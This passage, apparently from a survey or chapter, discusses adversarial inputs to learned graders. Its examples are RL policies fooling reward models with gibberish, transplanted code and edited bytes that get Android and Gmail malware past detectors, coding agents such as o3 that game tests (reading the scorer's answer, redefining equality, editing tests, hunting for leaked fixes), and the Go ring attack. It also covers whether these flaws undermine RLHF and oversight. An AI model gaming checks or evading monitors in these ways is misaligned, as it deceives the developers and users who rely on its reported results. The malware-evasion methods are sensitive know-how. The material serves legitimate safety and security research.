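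The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The team compared responses to 100 prompts.

| Source of the text | Mean score | Responses scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | n/a |
| 2,048 random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Policy with random permutation, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Policy with random permutation, after training | +43.78 | 100% |
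| Policy with another model's vocabulary, after training | +33.64 | 97.6% |

The responses mix repeated fragments of several languages with pieces of code. Asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the trained policy produced text dominated by programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule", and scored higher than GPT-5's story. A related reward model built on Qwen3-8B failed in the same way, with mean scores of +14.81 and +16.86, against +8.12 for GPT-5. RL found particular patterns that the reward model scores too highly. Other gibberish, such as random tokens, scores badly.

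In the version with another model's vocabulary, these patterns worked only at nearly full length. The first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about +7 on average, well below GPT-5's score, and adding the last 256 raised the score above +30. A policy that tried a short stretch of this gibberish would therefore get little reward.

Without the mapping, a policy might not get there. An ordinary policy starts with readable answers, which the reward model probably scores fairly well. Replacing part of a good answer with gibberish would usually lower its score, and an update that favours high scores would then push the policy back. With the mapping, the reward model receives nonsense from the first step, and the starting score of −18.15 is so low that almost any change could raise it. Training without a KL penalty also helped.

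The policy had moved well away from normal prose even before the permutation. A permutation changes which token appears but preserves repetition, so where the final text repeats a token dozens of times, the policy's own output did too. This suggests that RL without a KL penalty can reach very unusual text if the scores improve along the way.

Zhang and colleagues report no run without a mapping. Such a run, with and without the KL penalty, would show whether the mapping was necessary. Until someone does one, TOMPA is strong evidence that a leading reward model has these errors and that an outsider who sees only scores can find them, but weak evidence that an ordinary policy would find them during training.

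### Exploits that appeared without help

Gibberish has appeared in ordinary training, without a scrambled vocabulary, although against a much weaker grader. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained policies on mathematics with several kinds of verifier and regularly checked the rewards against GPT-4o's verdicts. When the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task, the policy learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of meaningless text.

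| Exploit | Grader | Help the policy received |
|---|---|---|
| Opening phrase with no answer | Qwen2.5-72B judge | none |
| Empty response | Qwen3-30B judge | none |
| Solution that stops before the answer | general-verifier | none |
| Single symbol, or long meaningless text | fine-tuned 1.5B verifier | none |
| Repeated prompt, missing punctuation, or gibberish inside a long text | three leading reward models | a second reward model to displease |
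| Gibberish throughout | leading 8B reward model | scrambled vocabulary, no KL penalty |

Most of the exploits that policies found unaided are responses that leave something out. These are easy to find because a policy only has to stop early, which it already does occasionally. They also don't require exact wording. A judge that accepts one opening phrase on many questions will probably accept similar ones, so a policy can be rewarded for producing any of them.

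The long meaningless text is the exception, and it weakens the assumption that a policy trained on ordinary language will keep writing it. The "AuthProvider" response also weakens that assumption, though the policy wrote it only briefly before moving to empty outputs. Neither case required a policy to reproduce a specific string exactly.

In the unaided runs by Zhao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, the policies had at most 7 billion parameters, and the judges had errors that a person could find in an afternoon by submitting blank answers. Hardening removed most of those errors with few drawbacks. These experiments give little indication of whether a capable policy trained for a long time against a hardened judge would find subtler wrong answers, fluent nonsense or no exploit at all.

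## Exploits in code and actions

A judge will accept any string as an answer, even an empty one, but code and actions must be valid. A program has to run to be useful to its author, and a game allows only legal moves. Whether a change is valid has little to do with its size. A malware author can add thousands of lines to a program without breaking it, or break it by changing a single byte.

### Disguising a program that has to keep working

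Many malware detectors assess a program without running it. They convert it into a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses in its code, and a classifier scores the list. Anyone who knows the classifier can calculate which features to change. Finding a working program that has those features is much harder. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in general terms and then solves it for Android apps.

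Let z be a malicious program, φ(z) its list of features, and f a score that is negative when the detector takes the program for a harmless one. The attacker looks for a series of edits T such that

f(φ(T(z))) < 0.

The edited program T(z) also has to meet four constraints.

- Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain kinds of edit. Some attackers can add code, for example, but can't safely remove any.
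- Preserved semantics: the program must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests that both versions must pass.
- Plausibility: a person who inspects the program must take it for a genuine one. Checking this usually requires human judgement.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the edits must survive any cleaning that happens before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

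Preserved semantics corresponds to the content constraint of Gilmer and colleagues. None of the four limits the size of the change.

The attacker may want a change δ in the features that no real program can produce exactly. Code that adds one feature often needs other code to work, and that code has features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, η, so that

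φ(T(z)) = φ(z) + δ + η.

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags any total above zero, and a malicious app totals 2.0. Adding two harmless-looking features with weights of −1.5 and −1.0 would lower the total to −0.5, and the detector would accept the app. But the code for one of them works only with a library whose feature has a weight of +0.7. The real app therefore totals 0.2, and the detector still flags it. The attacker has to add more harmless code, which will have its own side effects.

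Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about such attacks. If the classifier withstands every feature change that the limits on real programs allow, no real program will fool it. If some allowed change would fool the classifier, a matching program is guaranteed to exist only when the attacker has a valid edit that produces each allowed change. Someone editing an image has such edits because they can set each pixel without affecting the others. A malware author usually doesn't, and has to search for a program that fools the classifier.

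### The Android experiment

The team assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector, DREBIN, which adds up feature weights as in the example above. They transplanted pieces of working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. To estimate the side effects of each piece, they first inserted it into a nearly empty app. They only added code, which left the malicious part intact, and they put the added code behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs. Clean-up tools delete code that they can prove will never run, so the team built the conditions from logic puzzles that these tools can't easily solve.

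The data consisted of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious. DREBIN flagged 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set. The team also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Sec-SVM flagged 4,108 of the malicious apps. Every malicious app that the team rebuilt got past the detector that had flagged it.

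The 100 per cent success rate excludes apps on which the transplanting tool crashed. The tool finished without errors on 89.5 per cent of apps in the easiest setting and 73.3 per cent in the hardest. These figures are better estimates of how much malware the attack could disguise without fixes to the tool. Most transplants took less than 100 seconds.

Measuring the attacker's effort with a norm that counts changed features made the Sec-SVM defence look stronger than it was. Evading Sec-SVM took more added features than evading DREBIN, but an attacker using a program that transplants code automatically can add them with little extra effort. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little from those that evaded DREBIN on simple statistics, and most apps in both groups stayed within the normal range for harmless apps.

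The experiment is a limited test of validity. The team installed and started the apps on an emulator, which shows that they weren't badly broken but not that every function still worked. For plausibility, they relied on nearly all the added code coming from real apps. This code never runs, so a detector that monitors the running app would record the same behaviour as before.

A classifier whose score can only rise as features are added would make this attack useless. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an earlier Windows malware classifier of this kind had many false alarms and an average detection rate 13 per cent lower. An attacker could also reverse the procedure and insert a small malicious part into a harmless app.

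### A few bytes in an email attachment

Gmail's most thorough malware scanners each specialise in a type of file, and running all of them on every attachment would take too long. A small neural network called Magika therefore helps identify each file's type, so that Gmail can send it to the right scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes how researchers at Google and Google DeepMind exploited this by changing a handful of bytes.

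Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, the middle and the end. The researchers adapted GCG, the token search used against chatbots, to change bytes in place, and tested it on 1,130 files of 113 types. When the altered files did not have to keep working, changing five bytes made Magika misclassify them 90 per cent of the time.

They then restricted the search to bytes that can change without affecting how the file opens or runs, such as comments in JavaScript or file names inside a ZIP archive. On seven common file types, the attack needed 13 bytes to succeed 90 per cent of the time, compared with five without the restriction, and with more bytes it always succeeded. Many formats have plenty of these bytes, often more than 1,000 among the first 2,048.

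The researchers could compute exact gradients because Google had published Magika and Gmail was running the same version. To test the whole system, they altered a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed and emailed it to another account of their own. Gmail delivered it. They had to remove the file extension first, because Gmail appeared to send anything ending in .pdf straight to the PDF scanner. The file still opened correctly on Ubuntu, but other systems might not recognize it as a PDF. This was a single proof of concept, and the researchers report no case of a real attacker using the method.

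They next looked for a defence that would let Google keep publishing a version of Magika. Retraining the private model from a different random start cut the success rate of a ten-byte attack from 90 to 35 per cent. But an attacker could recover most of that loss by training several substitute models and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Training the model on attacks made it robust only to attacks that changed no more bytes than those used in training. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files, from 99 to 97 per cent when the training used ten-byte attacks and to below 90 per cent when it used 15-byte ones.

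Google's deployed defence scrambles the input with a secret key before the model reads it. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten, because more rounds would hide too much of the input from the model. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. The key is the kind of small, replaceable secret that Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep. An attacker who obtained the private model could still defeat the defence, and large changes to the input sometimes cause errors even when they are random.

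Magika is a better case for small-change attacks than the stop signs and cheques of earlier papers. The attacker starts with a particular file, needs it to keep working, and may find editing a few bytes easier than defeating a specialised scanner. But the change doesn't have to be small, since 100 altered bytes need not be more conspicuous than ten. The researchers counted bytes to measure how vulnerable the model was and to compare defences.

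### Coding agents that pass tests without solving the task

A coding agent is a policy that writes and runs code over many steps. Developers usually judge its work by automated tests, in which case an exploit is a submission that passes the tests without doing the task. The requirement that code be valid does little to limit exploits, because the agent can run its code, read the error messages and try again.

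METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found many such exploits when it tested OpenAI's o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program searched the scoring code's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish. In another run, o3 redefined equality so that any comparison with the right answer came out true.

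METR's tables give these counts for an early version of o3. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks, and HCAST is a broader set of software tasks.

| Tasks | Runs | Runs with an exploit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a training script (RE-Bench) | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Build a solver for programming contests (RE-Bench) | 28 | 12 | 42.9% |
| Write a fast processor program (RE-Bench) | 24 | 6 | 25.0% |
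| All of RE-Bench | 128 | 39 | 30.4% |
| All of HCAST | 1,087 | 8 | 0.7% |

METR thinks the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the entire scoring program there. The tasks were also harder, and the software around the model differed. METR's two methods for finding exploits each missed some that the other caught, so the counts may be too low.

A policy in training can easily reach exploits this common. If 30 per cent of responses contain an exploit, a group of eight would include at least one 94 per cent of the time. METR's evaluations gave o3 no reward, so METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what the model learned in earlier training.

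Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of these exploits. METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan with the stolen answer fitted the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions helped little on the training-script task. In 20 runs with each prompt, o3 planned an exploit 80 per cent of the time with the original prompt, 80 per cent when asked not to cheat, and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the increase to 95 per cent could be due to chance.

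Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, counted exploits without reading the code. They altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 where the description implies 2. They told the agents to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong, so any submission that passed had to be an exploit.

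GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54 per cent when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Some agents edited the tests, despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected value, or that counted a test's calls to a function and changed its output accordingly. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

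An honest agent can't pass an impossible task, so these rates show how often agents exploit tests when only an exploit will work, not how often they do so on tasks they could solve. The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent. On the SWE-bench version with contradictory tests, stricter instructions only cut it from 66 to 54 per cent, but letting the agent hand the task back to a person cut it from 54 to 9 per cent. Hiding the tests brought exploits close to zero but made the agents perform somewhat worse on ordinary tasks.

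### Measurements from 2026

Exploit rates have not followed a steady trend in newer models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

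The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes 50% of the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure.

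Long tasks leave more room for programs that pass the tests but do little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that combined those features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Instead of a working compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their expected outputs.

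Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues treat the whole difference between the two pass rates as reward hacking. For the worst tenth of runs, this gap grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. But an honest agent that built each feature properly and failed to connect them would show the same gap. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as we would expect if poor engineering caused much of the difference. The average gap is therefore not clear evidence of an exploit, as the table of test inputs is.

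An agent can also find the answer instead of working it out. Many benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have since fixed, and the fix may be on the web or in the project's stored history. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain, reports an audit by Cursor, which sells coding tools based partly on its own models. Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. Scores fell sharply when Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access.

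*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether agents would search for answers that were not available. Gui deleted all later versions of the code from the project's history and gave the agents no network access, so no search could succeed. On 18 of 20 tasks, at least one of eight recent models still tried to find the fix. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, looked for deleted versions in the project's storage, tried the network and then searched the rest of the disk.

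Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately, made no such attempts. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have this problem, which is hard to reconcile with Cursor's 63 per cent. The results may differ because only Cursor's agent could obtain the fix. Gui also counts ordinary browsing of the project's history as honest, even if it turns up later versions. Gui's definition of an attempt is otherwise broad. Listing the computer's installed libraries usually counts as the most serious kind, though a programmer might do it for good reasons. Gui attributes the behaviour to training in environments that leaked answers, but didn't test this explanation.

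### Tests and learned graders make different mistakes

In all these cases, the agents exploited a program that checks results. Such a program only runs the submission and compares some outputs with expected values, so it misses whatever its author didn't think to check. The exploit can be blatant, like the 2,900-line table, because nobody reads the code. It is not an adversarial input by the definition used here, since no learned system has made an error.

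A learned grader that reads the code makes different mistakes than tests do. It might notice the table but accept a wrong program that has neat structure and confident comments. So an agent's success at exploiting tests doesn't show whether it could fool such a grader, because the tests gave it no reason to try.

In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, models used as monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the exploits that had passed the tests on short problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger SWE-bench tasks. The agents wrote this code to pass the tests and had not been trained against the monitors, so these misses are ordinary errors. A policy trained on a monitor's verdicts could learn to write more of the code that the monitor misses. METR cites work by OpenAI in which training models not to exploit a task sometimes made them cheat in ways that were harder to detect.

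Developers can also fix a scoring program more precisely than a learned grader. Making test files read-only completely stops agents from editing them. To fix a learned grader, developers have to retrain it on examples and hope that it generalises, as with the hardened judges of written answers. For this reason, METR suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then repairing the scoring program, instead of penalising the model whenever the monitor flags an exploit.

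### Opponents that win by behaving oddly

A policy can also mislead another learned system through its actions alone. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) showed this with simulated robots that play physical games against each other. Each player observes the position of its opponent's body. A standard small-perturbation attack would edit those observations directly, but this attacker controlled only the victim's opponent and could change what the victim saw only by moving.

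Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that other researchers had trained by having copies play each other. They froze each victim policy and used RL to train a new opponent against it, with less than 3 per cent as much training experience as the victim had. In one game, the victim has to run past the opponent to a finishing line. An ordinary opponent stopped it in 47 per cent of games, and the adversarial opponent did so in 86 per cent. The adversarial opponent never stood up. It lay on the ground in a strange posture, and the victim often fell over by itself.

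To check that the posture was responsible, the researchers hid the opponent's position from the victim. The blinded victim beat the adversarial opponent in nearly every game but did worse against ordinary opponents. The attack was also less effective in a game between simpler, four-legged robots, where the victim observed fewer values describing the opponent's body.

These victims were not especially strong players, so better training might have removed the weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less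 than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it, but it won against KataGo by creating positions that the network misjudges. In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. The adversary first builds a small group inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds this group with a connected ring of stones, which the adversary then gradually encloses from outside. KataGo could usually still save the ring, but it treats the ring as safe until it is too late, and loses all of it.

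Such a position is an adversarial input that has to arise from legal moves, about half of them made by the victim. The adversary could plan for this because its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It also trained against weaker versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win, which gave it partial progress to learn from. A policy in ordinary training would rarely have this much help. But the attack didn't need gradients, and a person could learn the method. One member of the team, a strong amateur, used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a KataGo-based program.

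An earlier version of the attack exploited the scoring rules instead. It left stray stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to end the game too soon. Human players would have agreed to remove those stones, but under the rules used to score computer games, they kept the territory from counting, and KataGo lost. Go players objected that this was a technicality. A simple change to when KataGo may pass stopped the attack, much as read-only files stop an agent from editing tests. The ring attack still worked after that change because it depends on an error the network has learned.

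That error has been much harder to correct. Gleave and colleagues had already trained a robot victim against its adversary. The victim learned to beat that adversary, but the researchers could train a new one that won differently, by tripping the victim up. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences for KataGo and trained new adversaries against each.

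| Defence | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of ring positions | 91% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attackers and defenders | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network, trained from scratch | 78% |

Some of the defences worked well against known attacks. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably still involved capturing a ring, in variations the defended networks had not learned to recognise.

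## Whether unsolved adversarial examples undermine learned safety measures

Developers use learned graders to train policies, to screen what users send and to check finished models for dangerous behaviour. If nobody can build a grader that withstands attack, these safety measures may fail when they matter most. The argument that they will fail has four premises:

1. Every learned grader misjudges some inputs.
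2. The policy or person that the grader is meant to control can produce some of those inputs.
3. Training or deliberate effort will find them.
4. Developers will not correct the grader before its errors do serious damage.

All four premises have to hold for the same grader in the same use. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about a 41 per cent chance.

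### Plans that rely on helper models

The best-known case for worry is *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Adam Gleave and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI. Gleave also co-authored the attacks on game-playing policies. Many plans for making advanced AI safe use helper models to train or check a main model. If the main model can exploit the helpers, the plan may fail even though the helpers work well on ordinary inputs. The essay treats errors in the helpers as more worrying than errors in the main model, because a main model trained on a helper's mistakes can end up pursuing the wrong goal.

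The FAR.AI group rated five kinds of plan by the ability and incentive the main model would have to exploit its helper. They call the ratings subjective.

| Type of plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on a learned reward model | medium | high | high |
| Scalable oversight | medium | high | high |
| Imitation learning | medium | low | low to medium |
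| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | high | low | medium |
| Auditing tools | low | medium | low to medium |

Scalable oversight means giving human graders help from AI, for example by having models debate each other. Imitation learning trains a model to copy human demonstrations, so the model gains little from a grader's mistakes, but its performance stays at about the human level. Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to exceed that level. A model trained by imitation answers hard questions by asking copies of itself sub-questions, and a new model then learns to imitate the result. Auditing tools examine a model without providing a training signal.

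In these ratings, ability depends on computation and on access to the helper. Access ranges from knowing roughly how the evaluation works, to being able to query the helper, to having its weights and code. Incentive is highest when training maximises the helper's score. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), also from FAR.AI, predicts that future systems will still have some stage of training that optimises one model against another's output, so the first two rows will probably stay relevant.

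The lower rating for auditing tools assumes that audit results have little influence on training. Gleave and colleagues doubt that a laboratory would abandon an expensive model after one failed audit, and think it would more likely adjust the training and try again. Suppose an audit wrongly passes 5 per cent of dangerous models. If the laboratory audits 20 versions, all of them dangerous, and the errors are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. A dangerous model could therefore pass even if neither people nor the model tried to fool the audit.

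The essay also gives a 20 per cent chance that the problem will be solved before transformative AI arrives, 45 per cent that it will be solved afterwards and 35 per cent that it never will be. "Solved" here means that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

Gleave and colleagues concede that most earlier research on robustness concerned settings very different from the ones that matter here. Some differences make the problem harder, since a policy doesn't have to stay close to any starting input, but others make it easier, because many errors are harmless. In their example, a reward model for a self-driving car gives 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for a crash, but wrongly gives 3 for circling the block when there are certain stickers on road signs. A car that exploited this error would annoy its passengers but not hurt them. A grader can therefore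 still prevent the outcomes its designers most want to avoid, even if a policy can easily reach adversarial inputs.

### Do the errors exist, and can a policy reach them?

The evidence that every learned grader has errors is a long record of broken systems. In 2023 the FAR.AI group knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. This record doesn't prove that every learned grader has errors, and much of it comes from image classifiers. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini remarks that researchers know more about evaluating the robustness of these classifiers than about anything else in the field.

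One reason to expect graders to do better is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes this as a common theme of scalable oversight. AI assistance makes it easier for a person to check an answer, and further assistance can make it easier to check the assistant. If graders stay ahead of the policies they grade, their remaining errors might be too rare or too slight to matter.

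That hope depends on how hard a typical answer is to check, whereas optimisation favours the answers the grader judges least accurately. KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play but still loses to the ring attack. Higher average accuracy may leave fewer errors to find, but it is weak evidence that none remain. So the premise that every grader makes some mistakes is probably true, though it doesn't establish which mistakes matter.

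Whether a policy can reach those mistakes is a harder question. Many known errors occur on strings so improbable that a policy wouldn't produce them in any realistic number of samples. A successful gradient-based attack on a reward model therefore doesn't by itself show that training would fail. But some graders accept a blank answer, and small policies have found that kind of error on their own.

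The objection is much stronger for hardened judges, such as the one that held up in Li and colleagues' RL runs. But the policy in those runs was very small, and more capable policies may find errors that it could not. A policy that can run a token search on a copy of the grader, or on a similar model, isn't limited to strings it would write unaided.

### Search without a wish to search

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the need for a robust grader comes partly from a poor design choice, which is to build an agent that considers many plans and carries out whichever one a grader rates highest. Because such an agent aims for high ratings, it has an incentive to look for any plan that would fool the grader, and a more intelligent agent will look more effectively.

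Turner illustrates the alternative with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour, and the other wants to work hard and behave well. At first they act alike. As the first child grows cleverer, he notices that irrelevant things raise his mother's ratings, and he starts doing those instead of working. The second child has no reason to choose a plan that only looks like hard work. He still evaluates his plans, but his evaluations don't have to withstand a determined attack because he isn't trying to fool himself.

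The argument draws on the optimiser's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimated value to be overestimated. If all the options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option is overrated on average by 0.85 among three options, 3.2 among a thousand and 4.9 among a million. An agent therefore loses little by weighing a few sensible plans but more by searching a vast space. Learned graders can also make far larger errors than a normal distribution would produce, as the gibberish of Zhang and colleagues showed.

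One objection to Turner's argument is that training searches for exploits whatever the agent wants, since RL reinforces any output that scores well. The argument is compatible with this because it concerns how a finished agent makes decisions, and Turner accepts using a grader during training to instil the right values. It therefore answers only part of the premise that training or deliberate effort will find the errors. The FAR.AI essay makes a similar point from the other side of the debate, that the adversary may be just a fairly simple optimisation process.

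An agent's values still affect which exploits training reinforces, because RL can reinforce only outputs that the policy writes. Suppose an agent with good values writes an exploit once in a million responses, and an indifferent agent does so once in a thousand. In a run of 512,000 responses, the indifferent agent would write about 512 exploits even if training never raised its rate, while the agent with good values would have about a 50% chance or less of writing any. But training that rewards exploits can also weaken the values that kept them rare. METR found that o3 exploited scoring programs even though it said, when asked, that the user would not want this. Turner's approach requires a way to establish the right values early and maintain them, which may depend largely on a flawed grader.

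### Can developers correct the grader in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes the premise that correction will come too late. In an exchange with Gleave, he argued that the reward model in RLHF only has to be right about what the policy currently writes, because developers can keep collecting human judgements of those outputs and retraining the reward model on them. If the policy begins to exploit an error, the exploits turn up in the next batch, people mark them down, and retraining corrects the error.

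On this view, weak robustness makes RLHF more expensive because developers need feedback more often, but doesn't make RLHF fail. In a later discussion under *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a post about the KataGo attack, Greenblatt called RLHF "already very fault tolerant" and applied the same argument to debate and other forms of scalable oversight. Greenblatt also expects the cost to fall, since larger models seem to learn more from each judgement and companies have a commercial reason to improve RLHF.

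How often people have to give feedback depends on how fast an exploit spreads. Suppose an exploit starts in one response in a thousand and each update raises its odds by 10 per cent. After 50 updates it appears in about 10 per cent of responses, so people who read a hundred responses will see it and can correct the grader. If each update raises the odds by 30 per cent instead, after 50 updates the exploit appears in 99.8 per cent of responses and has replaced most of the policy's other behaviour. In one run by Li and colleagues, the policy went from coherent mathematics to empty answers in about 20 steps. People who give feedback on a schedule suited to slow drift could miss such a fast collapse as it happens, although a developer would almost certainly notice the empty answers afterwards.

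Gleave mostly accepted the argument as it applies to ordinary RLHF. At worst, the policy would jump from one exploit to the next and never become useful, which probably wouldn't be dangerous. But Gleave thinks training could require far more feedback, because poor robustness might make the amount needed grow exponentially instead of linearly.

Suppose that 20 oddities of style can each fool a reward model, alone or in any combination. The developer needs only 20 corrections if correcting one oddity also covers every combination that includes it, but 1,048,575 if every oddity and every combination needs its own. If that many corrections are needed, as Gleave pointed out, the developer might as well drop the reward model and have people grade the policy directly.

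The evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that hardening a judge on short strings also stopped it from accepting most empty responses, which were not in the training data. This suggests that one correction can cover many exploits. *Adversarial policies in Go* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that defending against any fixed attack was "quick and easy", but new attacks still beat the defended programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* *Securing AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that patches for machine learning systems often close a hole only partly and can be expensive or reduce performance.

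Greenblatt's argument also depends on people being able to recognise exploits. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks where they can't, such as judging a design too complex for any person to understand. Gleave suggested a partial solution in which people answer "I don't know" when they can't judge an output, and the grader learns to do the same. The grader would then have to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which is also an unsolved problem but perhaps easier than judging them all correctly.

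The two also disagree about whether temporary exploits do lasting damage. Gleave worries that rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, could create a part of the policy that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part, or might only teach it to avoid detection. Greenblatt doubts that occasional training on exploits would much change the policy's behaviour elsewhere. If Greenblatt is right, a developer can treat robustness as a question of how much to spend, but if Gleave is right, correction can come too late even when it removes every visible exploit.

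### Four rounds of correction

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated correction directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Human feedback on this scale would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. The graders trained on its preferences had 70 million parameters in most experiments and 160 million in some, and the policy had 410 million.

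In each of four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the simulated human chose between them. The team trained a new grader on these preferences, then ran 6,000 steps of RL against it. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policy could move far from its starting point.

In the first round, the policy's true score collapsed once its KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and eventually fell below zero. By comparison, the senseless twenty-token string in the earlier example needed 137 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive true score even at divergences this large. The graders did best when the team trained them on the preferences from all rounds so far instead of only the latest. Larger graders gave better results, especially when the team combined them across several rounds.

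These findings support Greenblatt on the main point. Fresh feedback about the current policy made the grader more accurate where the policy was exploiting it, and each round helped. But the gains became small after three rounds, and every design still showed some over-optimisation after four. Four rounds are too few to show whether further progress would need linearly or exponentially more feedback.

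The results give less support to the idea that training recovers by itself. When Wolf and colleagues continued each round from the previous policy instead of the original one, the policy over-optimised again in the second round. Its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, although policies that restarted from the original improved when the preference data was handled the same way. The continued policy's outputs had become less varied, which gave RL fewer different outputs to learn from. Scores improved on average when the starting point moved only part of the way towards the latest policy, but the runs that had gone most badly wrong did not recover.

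Restarting resembles a procedure Gleave had proposed in the exchange with Greenblatt. The developer trains a trial policy, corrects the grader using human feedback on the policy's exploits, then returns the policy to its earlier state and trains it again. The developer repeats this until people approve of the result, so the final policy has never received a reward for the exploits that people caught. Gleave expected this to need much more feedback than ordinary RLHF but to be safer.

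There is also a theoretical reason not to expect quick convergence. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem about models whose predictions change their later training data. Under its conditions, repeated retraining rapidly approaches a grader that would stay the same after another round of optimisation and retraining. One condition is that a small change in the grader causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. RL generally breaks this condition, because correcting one exploit may make a completely different one the best available. The theorem then doesn't guarantee convergence, though retraining may still work in practice.

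The experiment is good evidence that feedback can repair a grader that generalises badly. It does not test the case that worries Gleave most, in which outputs deceive the people giving the feedback. The simulated human's preferences defined the truth, so no output could fool the simulated human. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the study did not look for lasting changes in a policy's aims.

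### Hardening on inputs that nobody can produce

Developers can look for a grader's errors and train the grader on them before a policy exploits them. The easiest errors to find are often ones the policy would never reach. If training on those errors also removed the reachable ones, developers could use whichever attack was easiest to run and ignore whether its inputs were realistic.

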